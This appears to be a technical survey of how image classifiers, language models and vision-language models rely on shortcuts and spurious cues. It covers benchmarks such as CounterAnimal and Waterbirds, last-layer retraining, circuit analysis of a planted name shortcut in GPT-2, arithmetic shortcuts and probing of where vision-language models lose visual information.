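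They also removed CLIP's logo shortcut by deleting the parts of an early layer that responded most to text and retraining the classifier. Accuracy was then 85.2% on the original truck pictures and 85.0% with the logo. The shortcut therefore depended on those parts of the layer, which the classifier didn't need to recognise trucks.

The same paper describes a simple detector of manufacturing defects that relied on an invisible cue. The detector compared each new picture with pictures of good products, pixel by pixel, and missed 4% of defects. When the researchers switched to a better image-resizing method that smooths the pixels, it missed 26%, because the new method removed the fine pixel noise the detector had been relying on.

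### Animals on the wrong background

Backgrounds are the most studied visible cue. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on them, using animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, then had one CLIP model classify the pictures. CLIP can do this without further training by comparing a picture with 1,000 phrases, such as "A photo of" followed by a category name, and choosing the closest.

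For each animal, the researchers put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate in the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate in the hard group. They kept the 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, which left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 67.13% on the easy group and 36.95% on the hard one.

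A gap for that model was inevitable because its errors determined the groups, so the results for other models are more informative. Every other CLIP model tested also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Larger models had smaller gaps. More training data did little by itself, but carefully filtered data helped. For one mid-sized network, the gap was 20.94 points after training on 400 million unfiltered web images, 20.00 points after 2 billion, and 14.42 points after 2 billion filtered ones.

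Wang and colleagues also studied a simplified version of CLIP with one core feature and one cue. They proved that if the cue nearly always agrees with the caption and takes up enough of the picture, training aligns the cue with the caption, and the model does badly when the two conflict. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures of objects against coloured backgrounds, where each type of object usually had its own background colour. Naming the colour in the caption made the models no more robust than ordinary supervised training did, even though it might have helped them separate object from background.

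Supervised ImageNet models had smaller gaps than comparable CLIP models on CounterAnimal. The same mid-sized network lost 9.99 points when trained on ImageNet. This comparison favours the ImageNet models, since Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds based on CLIP's errors. In contrast, *From What to How* (2025) used different test pictures and found CLIP more robust to misleading cues than linear classifiers. Its test included 50 artefacts already known from earlier work. CLIP did worse when the misleading cue was text in the picture, which agrees with the logo experiment.

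Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, dispute that CounterAnimal measures the effect of backgrounds, because its easy and hard photographs also differ in pose, distance and angle. To find the cause of each error, they blocked CLIP's access to one group of image regions at a time and measured how much this weakened the image's match with the category it had chosen. By this measure, the background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group. In most errors, CLIP was responding to the animal but confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

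This method may underestimate the influence of backgrounds. Grass could tip a close decision between a jaguar and a cheetah even if the animal's fur mattered more to the score, and the error would count as a confusion between similar animals.

A direct test is to change the background and leave the object alone. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. In the 2026 conference version of *Concept Regions Matter*, people gave the edits an average rating of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. Other editing artefacts may account for part of the drop, but an effect this large and uneven is hard to explain without the change of background. CLIP therefore does seem to use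 backgrounds, as CounterAnimal indicated, but CounterAnimal seems to be an unreliable measure of how much.

### Is the core feature missing or outweighed?

A model that fails on a polar bear on grass may have no good representation of polar bears, or it may have one and give the background too much weight. As in the earlier two-feature example, a new readout can tell these cases apart. Kirichenko and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2022, called last-layer retraining:

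1. Train the whole network in the usual way on the biased data.
2. Discard the final classification layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take a small set of new examples in which the cue is uninformative. For Waterbirds, this means equal numbers of land birds on land, land birds on water, water birds on land and water birds on water.
4. Fit a new final layer to the frozen representations of these examples, with a penalty on large weights that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
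5. Repeat the fit with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

The new layer can only reweight features the network extracts, so if accuracy on the worst group rises sharply, the representation already contained the core feature.

The table compares the method's accuracy on the worst group with that of group DRO, which gives extra weight during training to whichever group the network currently handles worst. Group DRO retrains the entire network and requires a group label for every training example.

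| Benchmark | Task | Cue | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

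The last two benchmarks are text tasks, for which the researchers used BERT. Because the cue did help on typical examples, the method lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data.

If a new last layer does about as well as group DRO, group DRO may also work mainly by changing the last layer's weights. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained both ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO had improved the last layer but not the representation of birds. On the other benchmarks, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points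 after refitting.

They also tested whether the networks learned the core feature during pretraining or fine-tuning. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds, reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before training the new last layer raised this to 92.9%. With a larger network pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet categories, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%, so fine-tuning added almost nothing. Many of the birds in Waterbirds are categories in that larger collection, which makes the benchmark a weak test of what networks learn from fine-tuning. On hair colour, satellite images and chest X-rays, fine-tuning improved every network they tried.

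*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examines why reweighting works, using small networks trained on lists of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the core feature was the product of ten of these numbers, and the cue was the product of four others, which is easier to learn. The cue agreed with the right answer 90% of the time. The networks developed a separate group of units for each feature, and the units for the cue remained even after the network had fully learned the core feature. Retraining the last layer reduced the weights attached to the cue's units, and the paper reports the same mechanism in several image datasets. Simpler and more reliable cues also made the core feature slower to learn, so a network with limited data or training time may not fully learn it.

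### When the core feature is lost

Last-layer retraining fails if the representation doesn't contain the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found one such case using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the right answer in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy for coats and dresses, but not for cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart. But when just 1% of the training examples broke the correlation, the new layer came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the digits.

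A perfect correlation did less damage on Waterbirds than in the digit experiment. A network fine-tuned only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with grey. The networks in the digit experiment had no pretraining, but this one started from ImageNet weights, so it probably had features for birds before the biased training began.

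The new layer also needs to be trained on balanced data. *Birds of a Feather* (2026) builds a harder test from CounterAnimal, using pairs of similar animals such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. In training, each animal appears on only one kind of background, and the test includes images with the backgrounds swapped. When a new layer is trained on such data, no example shows that the label depends on the animal rather than the background, even if the encoder represents both.

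In *Freeze then Train*, Ye and colleagues found that the core feature can also be lost because it is noisy. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, begin with a simple model. In the training data, the label equals the core feature plus random noise of size η_core, and the cue equals the label plus random noise of size η_cue. The best prediction of the label then gives the core feature the weight

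α = η_cue² / (η_core² + η_cue²)

and gives the cue the weight 1 − α. Training has no reason to prefer the core feature beyond this, because it simply favours the less noisy source.

Suppose the network has compressed both features into one number with these weights, and the cue becomes pure noise at test time. If the core feature is half as noisy as the cue, α is 0.8. A new readout can restore the core feature to full strength by multiplying the number by 1.25, which gives the cue a weight of only 0.25. If the core feature is twice as noisy as the cue, α is 0.2. The readout then has to multiply by 5, which gives the cue a weight of 4. A smaller multiplier would let in less noise but leave the core feature weak.

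For a two-layer linear network, Ye and colleagues prove that when the core feature is less noisy than the cue, the error after refitting approaches at most 1 + η_core²/η_cue² times the lowest possible error. When the core feature is much noisier than the cue, the error stays far above the minimum no matter how long the network is trained.

They tested this on real networks by flipping some of the labels, so that the core feature no longer determined the label perfectly. They then compared a new last layer fitted to the pretrained representation with one fitted to the fine-tuned representation. On images that combined objects with digits, fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the digit, and lowered it by up to 12 points when the core feature was noisier.

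On Waterbirds, where the background is misleading in 5% of training pictures, fine-tuning with clean labels raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points. Fine-tuning was already harmful at 6% core noise, and at 10% it lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points. The CelebA results fit the theory less closely, because fine-tuning still helped slightly at 10% core noise even though the cue disagreed with the label about 6% of the time.

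The pretrained representation had performed better, so these losses happened during fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues therefore kept a compressed copy of the pretrained features frozen and fine-tuned the rest of the network. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, this raised worst-group accuracy after refitting from 87.6% to 92.4%. The standard benchmarks have fairly clean labels, so the 2022 results may be too optimistic for tasks where experts often disagree about the right answer.

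### Later tests on larger encoders

The 2022 experiments relied heavily on ResNet-50, which is small by later standards. Tests on larger pretrained encoders also suggest that cues often outweigh a core feature that is present. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to cut out the objects in each picture and passed the cut-outs to frozen encoders, including CLIP-like ones. Without the surroundings, the encoders could recognise the objects, with accuracy reaching 100% on UrbanCars, a set of cars in misleading settings, and nearly 100% on Waterbirds.

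Choosing the right cut-out is the difficult part. One version of the method picks the cut-out that gives the correct answer the highest probability, so it needs to know the answer in advance. Scores from that version show what the encoder can represent, but a working system would do worse.

The linear layer that Stojnić and colleagues trained against JPEG traces gives similar evidence without altering the images. They added it to frozen versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model from Google) and several other large encoders. Distraction generally fell, and the encoders recognised ordinary pictures as well as before or slightly better. In many cases they also improved on sketches, artistic renderings and corrupted photographs, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive to metadata. The layer couldn't add information about the objects, so the improvement came from giving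 more weight to what the encoder already represented. The layer sometimes made results worse for DINOv2, which had been among the least sensitive.

Reweighting can't correct every error. On CounterAnimal, Agarwal and colleagues classed 60.4% of CLIP's errors as confusions between visually similar categories. If the encoder doesn't represent the details that distinguish a jaguar from a cheetah, a new readout can't recover those details, whatever the background.

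## How do language models carry shortcuts internally?

For a language model to use a shortcut without writing out any reasoning, information has to move from the cue's position in the text to the position where the model answers. Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate vector of activations for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each vector separately. In models that generate text, such as GPT-2, information moves only forward, so a token's vector contains no information about later tokens.

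### Word overlap and extractability

Early work inferred shortcuts from models' mistakes. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected the models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. That rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

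In MNLI, a standard training set for this task, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it. Of the 261, 133 have a negation only in the first sentence, so a model can label them correctly using the negation shortcut described earlier.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a conflict set of sentence pairs that break the rule. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, did well on ordinary test pairs but got 0% right on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The same version of BERT had done well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects, so the failure was probably not due to missing information. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failure less severe. BERT learned the task from MNLI, so fine-tuning added this shortcut.

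This doesn't explain why fine-tuning favoured word overlap over grammar when BERT encoded both. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the choice depends on how easily the model learns to detect each feature (its extractability) and on how many training examples count against the shortcut because they contain the cue without the core feature.

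They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a classifier trained on the earlier ones. A feature that the classifier learns quickly takes few bits. The relative extractability of the core feature is

MDL(cue) / MDL(core feature),

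so a low value means that the cue is much easier to learn. Unlike an ordinary probe, the classifier could change all of the model's weights, so MDL measures what the model can easily learn rather than what its frozen representations contain.

The first test used a small network without pretraining, which classified lists of ten numbers. The cue was that the list contained a 2, which took about 400 bits. When the core feature was that the list contained a 1 (about 300 bits), the network stopped relying on the cue once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched (about 398,000 bits), the network relied on the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

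Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 sets of sentences. In one set, the core feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the cue was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Across the sets, models needed less evidence against the cue when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. The correlation between cue and label came from the fine-tuning data, but pretraining influenced whether the models used the cue.

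*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in models trained by reinforcement learning. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that extractability is hard to apply when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt, because its weights don't change.

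### Actor names in film reviews

To see how a shortcut works inside a model, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They shortened film reviews to two sentences and arbitrarily chose one actor to appear in positive reviews and another to appear in negative ones. They put these names into 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72 reviews, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then tested it on the same reviews with different names:

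| Test reviews | Original name | Actor planted in positive reviews | Actor planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% right | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% right | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model almost always predicted the label associated with that name. Even when a name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label in 80% of them, accuracy on reviews with misleading names fell by 4 points.

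To trace how the name affects the answer, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the copied activation only to selected later components. This separates a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components. They took 200 positive reviews that named the actor associated with negative ones, and copied in activations from versions of the same reviews where a random name of the same length and gender replaced the actor's.

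One attention head in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers had the largest direct effect, and two heads in the layer before had smaller effects. Eshuijs and colleagues call these three "label heads". No MLP had much direct effect, but the MLPs, especially the first layer's, affected what the label heads copied. The MLPs apparently add information about the actor at the name's position, and the label heads copy it to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of one label.

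The researchers tested this route by copying its activations from runs with the name of the actor associated with negative reviews into runs with a random name. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points. Putting the actor's name in the text lowered it by 19.5 points, so the route accounts for a little over half of the effect.

A name in a review can start to favour a label before the model has processed the whole review. Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as deciding this early, but the answer isn't final at that point. Suppose a review names an actor associated with positive reviews and then says that the writer fell asleep. The vector at the name's position can already favour "positive", although it contains nothing about falling asleep. The label heads copy this information at the end of the prompt, when the rest of the review is also available and can outweigh it.

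### Head-based Token Attribution

The researchers turned this finding into a method for detecting shortcuts, called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the attention heads whose output strongly favours one label. It then gives each token i the score

HTA(i) = Σ_h a_h(i) · LD(x_i W_h).

The sum runs over the selected heads. The attention weight a_h(i), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly head h draws on token i when it writes to the end of the prompt. The vector x_i is the token's representation as it enters the head's layer, and the matrix W_h describes how the head transforms what it copies. LD is the difference between the raw scores that the result would give the two labels. If a name has an attention weight of 0.5 and a label difference of 4, the head adds 2 to the name's score. For a word with the same label difference but an attention weight of 0.05, it adds only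 0.2.

HTA separated planted names from random ones more clearly than two established methods did. It needs only one run of the model, while LIME, one of the other two methods, needs a run for each of at least a thousand altered copies of every review. HTA also picked out a natural shortcut. In a review that ended with the rating "4/10", it gave the highest score to "10", where the rating becomes clear.

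Switching off the label heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. On negative reviews that named the actor associated with positive reviews, accuracy rose from 31.6% to 61.8%. Accuracy changed by less than 1 point on reviews with their original names, so the model didn't need these heads to classify ordinary reviews.

The researchers chose the actors arbitrarily, so this shortcut came from fine-tuning. Weaker shortcuts may be harder to isolate. When fewer training reviews contained the names, more components contributed to the effect, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head responded to planted and random names alike.

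### Cue words with new neighbours

Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents the cue word itself. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on Amazon reviews and online comments. They filtered the training data so that every review with "book" was positive, every review with "movie" was negative, and every comment with "people" was toxic. They then ran single words through the model to find those whose last-layer representations were most similar to each cue word's.

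| Cue word | Label in training | Some neighbours before fine-tuning | Some neighbours after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| movie | negative | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| book | positive | store, library, material | perfect, amazingly, remarkable |
| people | toxic | women, person, group | stupidity, idiots, dumb |

They measured the change with what they call a spurious score:

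(1/K) Σ |f(n_i) − f(n_i′)|.

Here n_i and n_i′ are the word's K = 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, and f is the probability that a reference model, trained on unfiltered data, gives to one of the two labels. The score for "movie" was 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on a random sample. The score for "film" was 0.03 in both cases, so the association with "movie" did not spread to a word with nearly the same meaning.

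If "movie" and "disappointing" have nearly the same representation, retraining the last layer may not be enough to separate them. Chew and colleagues therefore dispute Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ordinary fine-tuning produces features good enough for a new last layer. They instead penalised changes from the model's pretrained state during fine-tuning. Penalising changes in the words' representations lowered the score for "movie" to 2.28, and penalising changes in the weights lowered it to 4.83. The resulting classifiers did almost as well on data without the planted association as on data with it.

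The pretrained model didn't group these cue words with words of praise or abuse, so this shortcut also came from fine-tuning. The neighbours don't show which part of the network created the shortcut, because words that favour the same label tend to have similar representations in a classifier's last layer, whatever the earlier layers did.

### Overlap between task and cue directions

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposed a way to tell when a cue that a model encodes will do harm. At each layer, Singh trained one linear probe to predict the right answer and another to predict the cue. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, the overlap is

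|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

The overlap is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. Singh hypothesized that a cue does the most damage when the overlap is high in the later layers.

The experiments used two small models, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on data with three cues. For film reviews, one cue was letter case, with negative examples in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and another was a label such as "Speaker 1:" before the text. For MNLI, the cue was word overlap. The table shows results when 99% of the training examples followed the cue. The gap is accuracy on test data where the cue always works minus accuracy on data where it doesn't help.

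| Cue | Model | Gap in points | Approximate overlap in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 51 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 39 | 0.31 to 0.34 |
| Speaker label | Llama | 30 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Speaker label | Gemma | 15 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 11 | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Capitals had the highest overlap and the largest gaps, which supports the hypothesis. Otherwise the overlap predicts failure poorly. For capitals, Gemma had more overlap than Llama but a smaller gap. Llama's gap was twice as large for speaker labels as for word overlap, although the two cues had about the same overlap between directions. In separate runs with more training data, the overlap for speaker labels ended below 0.01, but the gaps were 14.0 points for Llama and 11.5 for Gemma. Singh doesn't report a correlation coefficient, and six combinations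 of cue and model would be too few for a reliable one.

A low overlap doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In the worked example at the start, the overlap between the core feature and the cue is 0, yet the model can follow the cue completely.

Singh also added a training penalty that discourages alignment between the task and the cue. Accuracy on examples where the cue didn't help improved for capitals and word overlap but not for speaker labels. The penalty used probes trained on balanced data, which ordinary fine-tuning didn't have, so that data may explain part of the improvement. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, an odd coincidence for separate training runs, so the result needs replication.

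Fine-tuning added the two planted cues. Llama's accuracy without the capitals cue was 93.2% after training on unaltered reviews, but 49.0% after training on a set in which 99% of reviews followed the cue. For word overlap, the gap also grew as more of the fine-tuning examples followed the cue.

### Facts that skip a step

Some questions, like the earlier one about the tower and the capital, call for combining two facts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born can find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. Or it can skip the year and link Johansson directly to the United States because the two often appear together in its training text.

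Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested how well models combine facts when such associations can't help (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that models could answer by guessing. Models scored nearly three times lower on the remaining questions. This shortcut relies on a correlation in the pretraining text, so it can form without fine-tuning.

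On shortcut-free questions for which the best models knew both facts, they gave the right final answer about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

Yang and colleagues then used Patchscopes to look for the intermediate answer inside the models. This method copies the vector of one token at one layer into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue the text. If a vector from the Johansson question makes the model write "1984", the vector probably encoded that year. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) filters the outputs because vectors from early layers can produce noisy text that mentions the right entity by accident.

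Yang and colleagues found that the intermediate answer showed up more often in the types of question that models answered well, such as those that go through a country. This links an internal intermediate answer to success at combining facts. It is only indirect evidence about shortcuts, because the study compared questions that go through a country with questions that go through a year, not questions with and without shortcuts. The survey *Opening the Black Box* nevertheless cites the work as showing that models skip the intermediate answer when they use a shortcut.

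The failed knowledge edits mentioned earlier provide more direct evidence. *Opening the Black Box* reports that Ju and colleagues traced many of them to "shortcut neurons" that hold the direct link.

A model may also fail to combine facts when it has no shortcut. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that associations from earlier training could not help. The models completely failed to combine these facts unless they wrote out the steps.

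Facts from pretraining seem easier to combine, and later models are much better at combining them. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The facts in each question are unrelated enough that models are unlikely to have memorised the link between them, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%.

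Gemini scored 46% and 18% when the question wasn't followed by a list of numbers from 1 to 300. The list contains no relevant information, but it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. The test couldn't fully rule out that Gemini wrote out hidden reasoning. If the scores are right, older models' failures don't show that language models in general need shortcuts to answer such questions without writing out their reasoning.

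### Arithmetic without written steps

Arithmetic makes it easier to rule out memorised facts. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as "a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, what is c?" All arithmetic was modulo 23, so numbers wrapped round to 0 after 22. The model had to answer immediately.

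When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model solved 100% of problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on problems that long.

Activation patching suggested that the model calculated one step at a time. Changing the first number affected activations at the end of each equation, and the effect moved to later layers with each step. When the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the second equation's result the same, the effect faded after the second step, as expected if later steps use only that result.

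Another test limited how far back each token could draw information. Each equation was six tokens long. With a limit of six tokens, the model could not solve the problems at all, but accuracy recovered quickly once the limit extended into the previous equation.

By contrast, when the model was trained on equations in varied order, its accuracy fell from 100% on two-step problems to 43% on five-step ones, even when the test equations were in the right order. Most of the errors came from equations that subtract a variable. On five-step problems, accuracy was 92% with no such equations, 20% with one, and 4% with two.

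Lin and colleagues explain this with a shortcut in which the model chains the numbers together with their signs and ignores the structure of the equations. Consider two versions of a problem:

| | Chaining works | Chaining fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22 | m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22 |
| Correct answer | 22 | 22 |
| Chained calculation | 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22 | 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23 |

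The shortcut also explains why the order of the test equations made little difference, since the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. For the model trained on a fixed order, however, subtracting variables lowered accuracy only slightly, even on seven-step problems. That model could rely on a different regularity, because the variable in each equation always came from the equation before, so it never had to search for the right one.

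Neither GPT-2 model was pretrained, so both learned their methods from the arithmetic problems. The order of the equations was enough to determine whether a model learned to calculate in steps or to chain numbers.

Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in large pretrained models. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems with no such equations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models also did badly on three-step problems with two such equations. Lin and colleagues didn't examine the models' activations in these tests, so the errors might reflect the difficulty of reversed subtraction rather than number-chaining. The tests also don't show whether any shortcut came from pretraining or later training.

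## Do vision-language models fail at seeing or at answering?

Developers usually pretrain a vision-language model's vision encoder and language model separately, then join them with a small network called the projection. The encoder produces one vector for each patch of the picture, and the projection converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the words of the question.

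When the answer is wrong, any of the three parts may be responsible. Researchers can check which by reading the answer from the representations after each part and comparing the accuracy of each readout with that of the written answer. If a readout from the encoder is accurate and the written answer isn't, the information was available but the model failed to use it later. That alone isn't evidence of a shortcut, since the model may be guessing.

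### Near chance with a capable encoder

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on six tasks that depend on the picture and need almost no background knowledge. In three of them, one picture has a marked point, and the model must pick the matching point from four in a second picture. The match may be the same spot in different light or from another angle (low-level matching), the same part of a different animal or car (semantic correspondence), or a part with the same function, such as a handle (object affordance). The other three tasks ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, which of two artworks matches a third in style, and which picture shows a different object from the rest.

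They tested four vision-language models that shared a language model, Vicuna, but had different encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, a supervised ImageNet network, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The encoders stayed frozen while the projections were trained, so each model contained the same encoder that the researchers tested by itself. To test an encoder alone on a matching task, they chose the point whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point, using cosine similarity, which is Singh's overlap without the absolute value.

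This readout has no trainable parts, so it can't have learned the task itself. Only the depth task needed extra training, for a network that turns the encoder's features into a depth map. These are the results for DINOv2:

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Vision-language model | Same model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
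| Object affordance | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Depth | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Different object | 25% to 33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The encoder alone beat the vision-language model in all 24 combinations of task and encoder. A better encoder didn't give a better model. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it wasn't the best on any. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained further along with the rest of the model, also generally did worse than their own encoders.

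The models chose some answer letters more often than others, and these letters were much the same whether the picture was real or blank. This explains how some scores could fall below chance.

### Lost information, a bad prompt or an unused picture?

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. One was that the projection or the language model might destroy the visual information, so they repeated the encoder readout on the image's vectors after the projection and at each layer of the language model. The readout mostly worked as well as before. The clearest losses came in the last layer, where DINOv2's vectors became much less useful for judging art style and object affordance. The model with the ImageNet encoder represented art style better in its later layers than at the start, yet only 53% of its answers were right.

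The prompt might also have caused the failures. To test this, the researchers put one, five or ten trainable vectors in front of the question and trained only those vectors on 1,000 examples of the task. This is like searching for a better prompt without being limited to real words. One vector helped slightly, and adding more made little further difference.

*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) had more success with trainable vectors on visual reasoning problems, but placed them after the prompt. Information in these language models passes only from earlier positions to later ones, so vectors placed there can't change how the model represents the picture, only how it uses that representation. Both papers therefore attribute the problem to how the language model uses the picture, though they differ on how far a learned prompt can fix it.

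Finally, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model one at a time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy the most. Its attention also shifted towards the marked points, which no layer or head had consistently focused on before. The improvement was smaller on the task of finding the different object.

Fine-tuning the language model also weakened its preference for certain letters. The researchers measured this with the total variation distance between the model's answers and the right answers,

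TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|,

where p_i and q_i are the shares of each letter in the two sets. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters and a model always answers A, the distance is 0.75. On low-level matching it was 0.494 at first, 0.500 after fine-tuning the encoder, 0.364 after fine-tuning the projection and 0.121 after fine-tuning the language model. A model that guessed all four letters equally often would score about 0, so the gain in accuracy is the better evidence that the language model had started to use the picture.

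### Where the dog breeds disappear

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, also read out the answer at each stage, but with trained linear probes. They averaged the vectors at each stage into one vector per picture and used shuffled labels as a control. A further probe read the language model's final output vectors, just before they become words. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, they found:

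| Task | Encoder | After projection | Language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 97.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Dog breeds | 90.4% | 87.2% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Bird species | 90.0% | 85.0% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| Counting one to four objects | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Above, below, left or right | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% | 37.6% |

On dogs, the probe on the output did only 6.5 points better than the written answer. If the language model had identified the breed and merely failed to write its name, the gap should have been far larger, so most of the loss came before the choice of words. InstructBLIP, another model in the study, did have trouble with the wording. On one set of common objects, the probe on its output was right 95.0% of the time, but its written answers only 70.0%.

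This result is compatible with that of Fu and colleagues, who found the visual information intact through most of the language model. They read it from the vectors of particular image patches. Information can remain in those vectors without reaching the position where the model produces its answer, and it may also be hard to recover from an average over all the output vectors.

A larger language model helped only partly. With a 34-billion-parameter language model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, LLaVA-NeXT named 49.4% of the dog breeds correctly, while the probe on its encoder reached 91.0%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the gap to the training that connects the encoder to the language model, since only 0.17% of the examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds.

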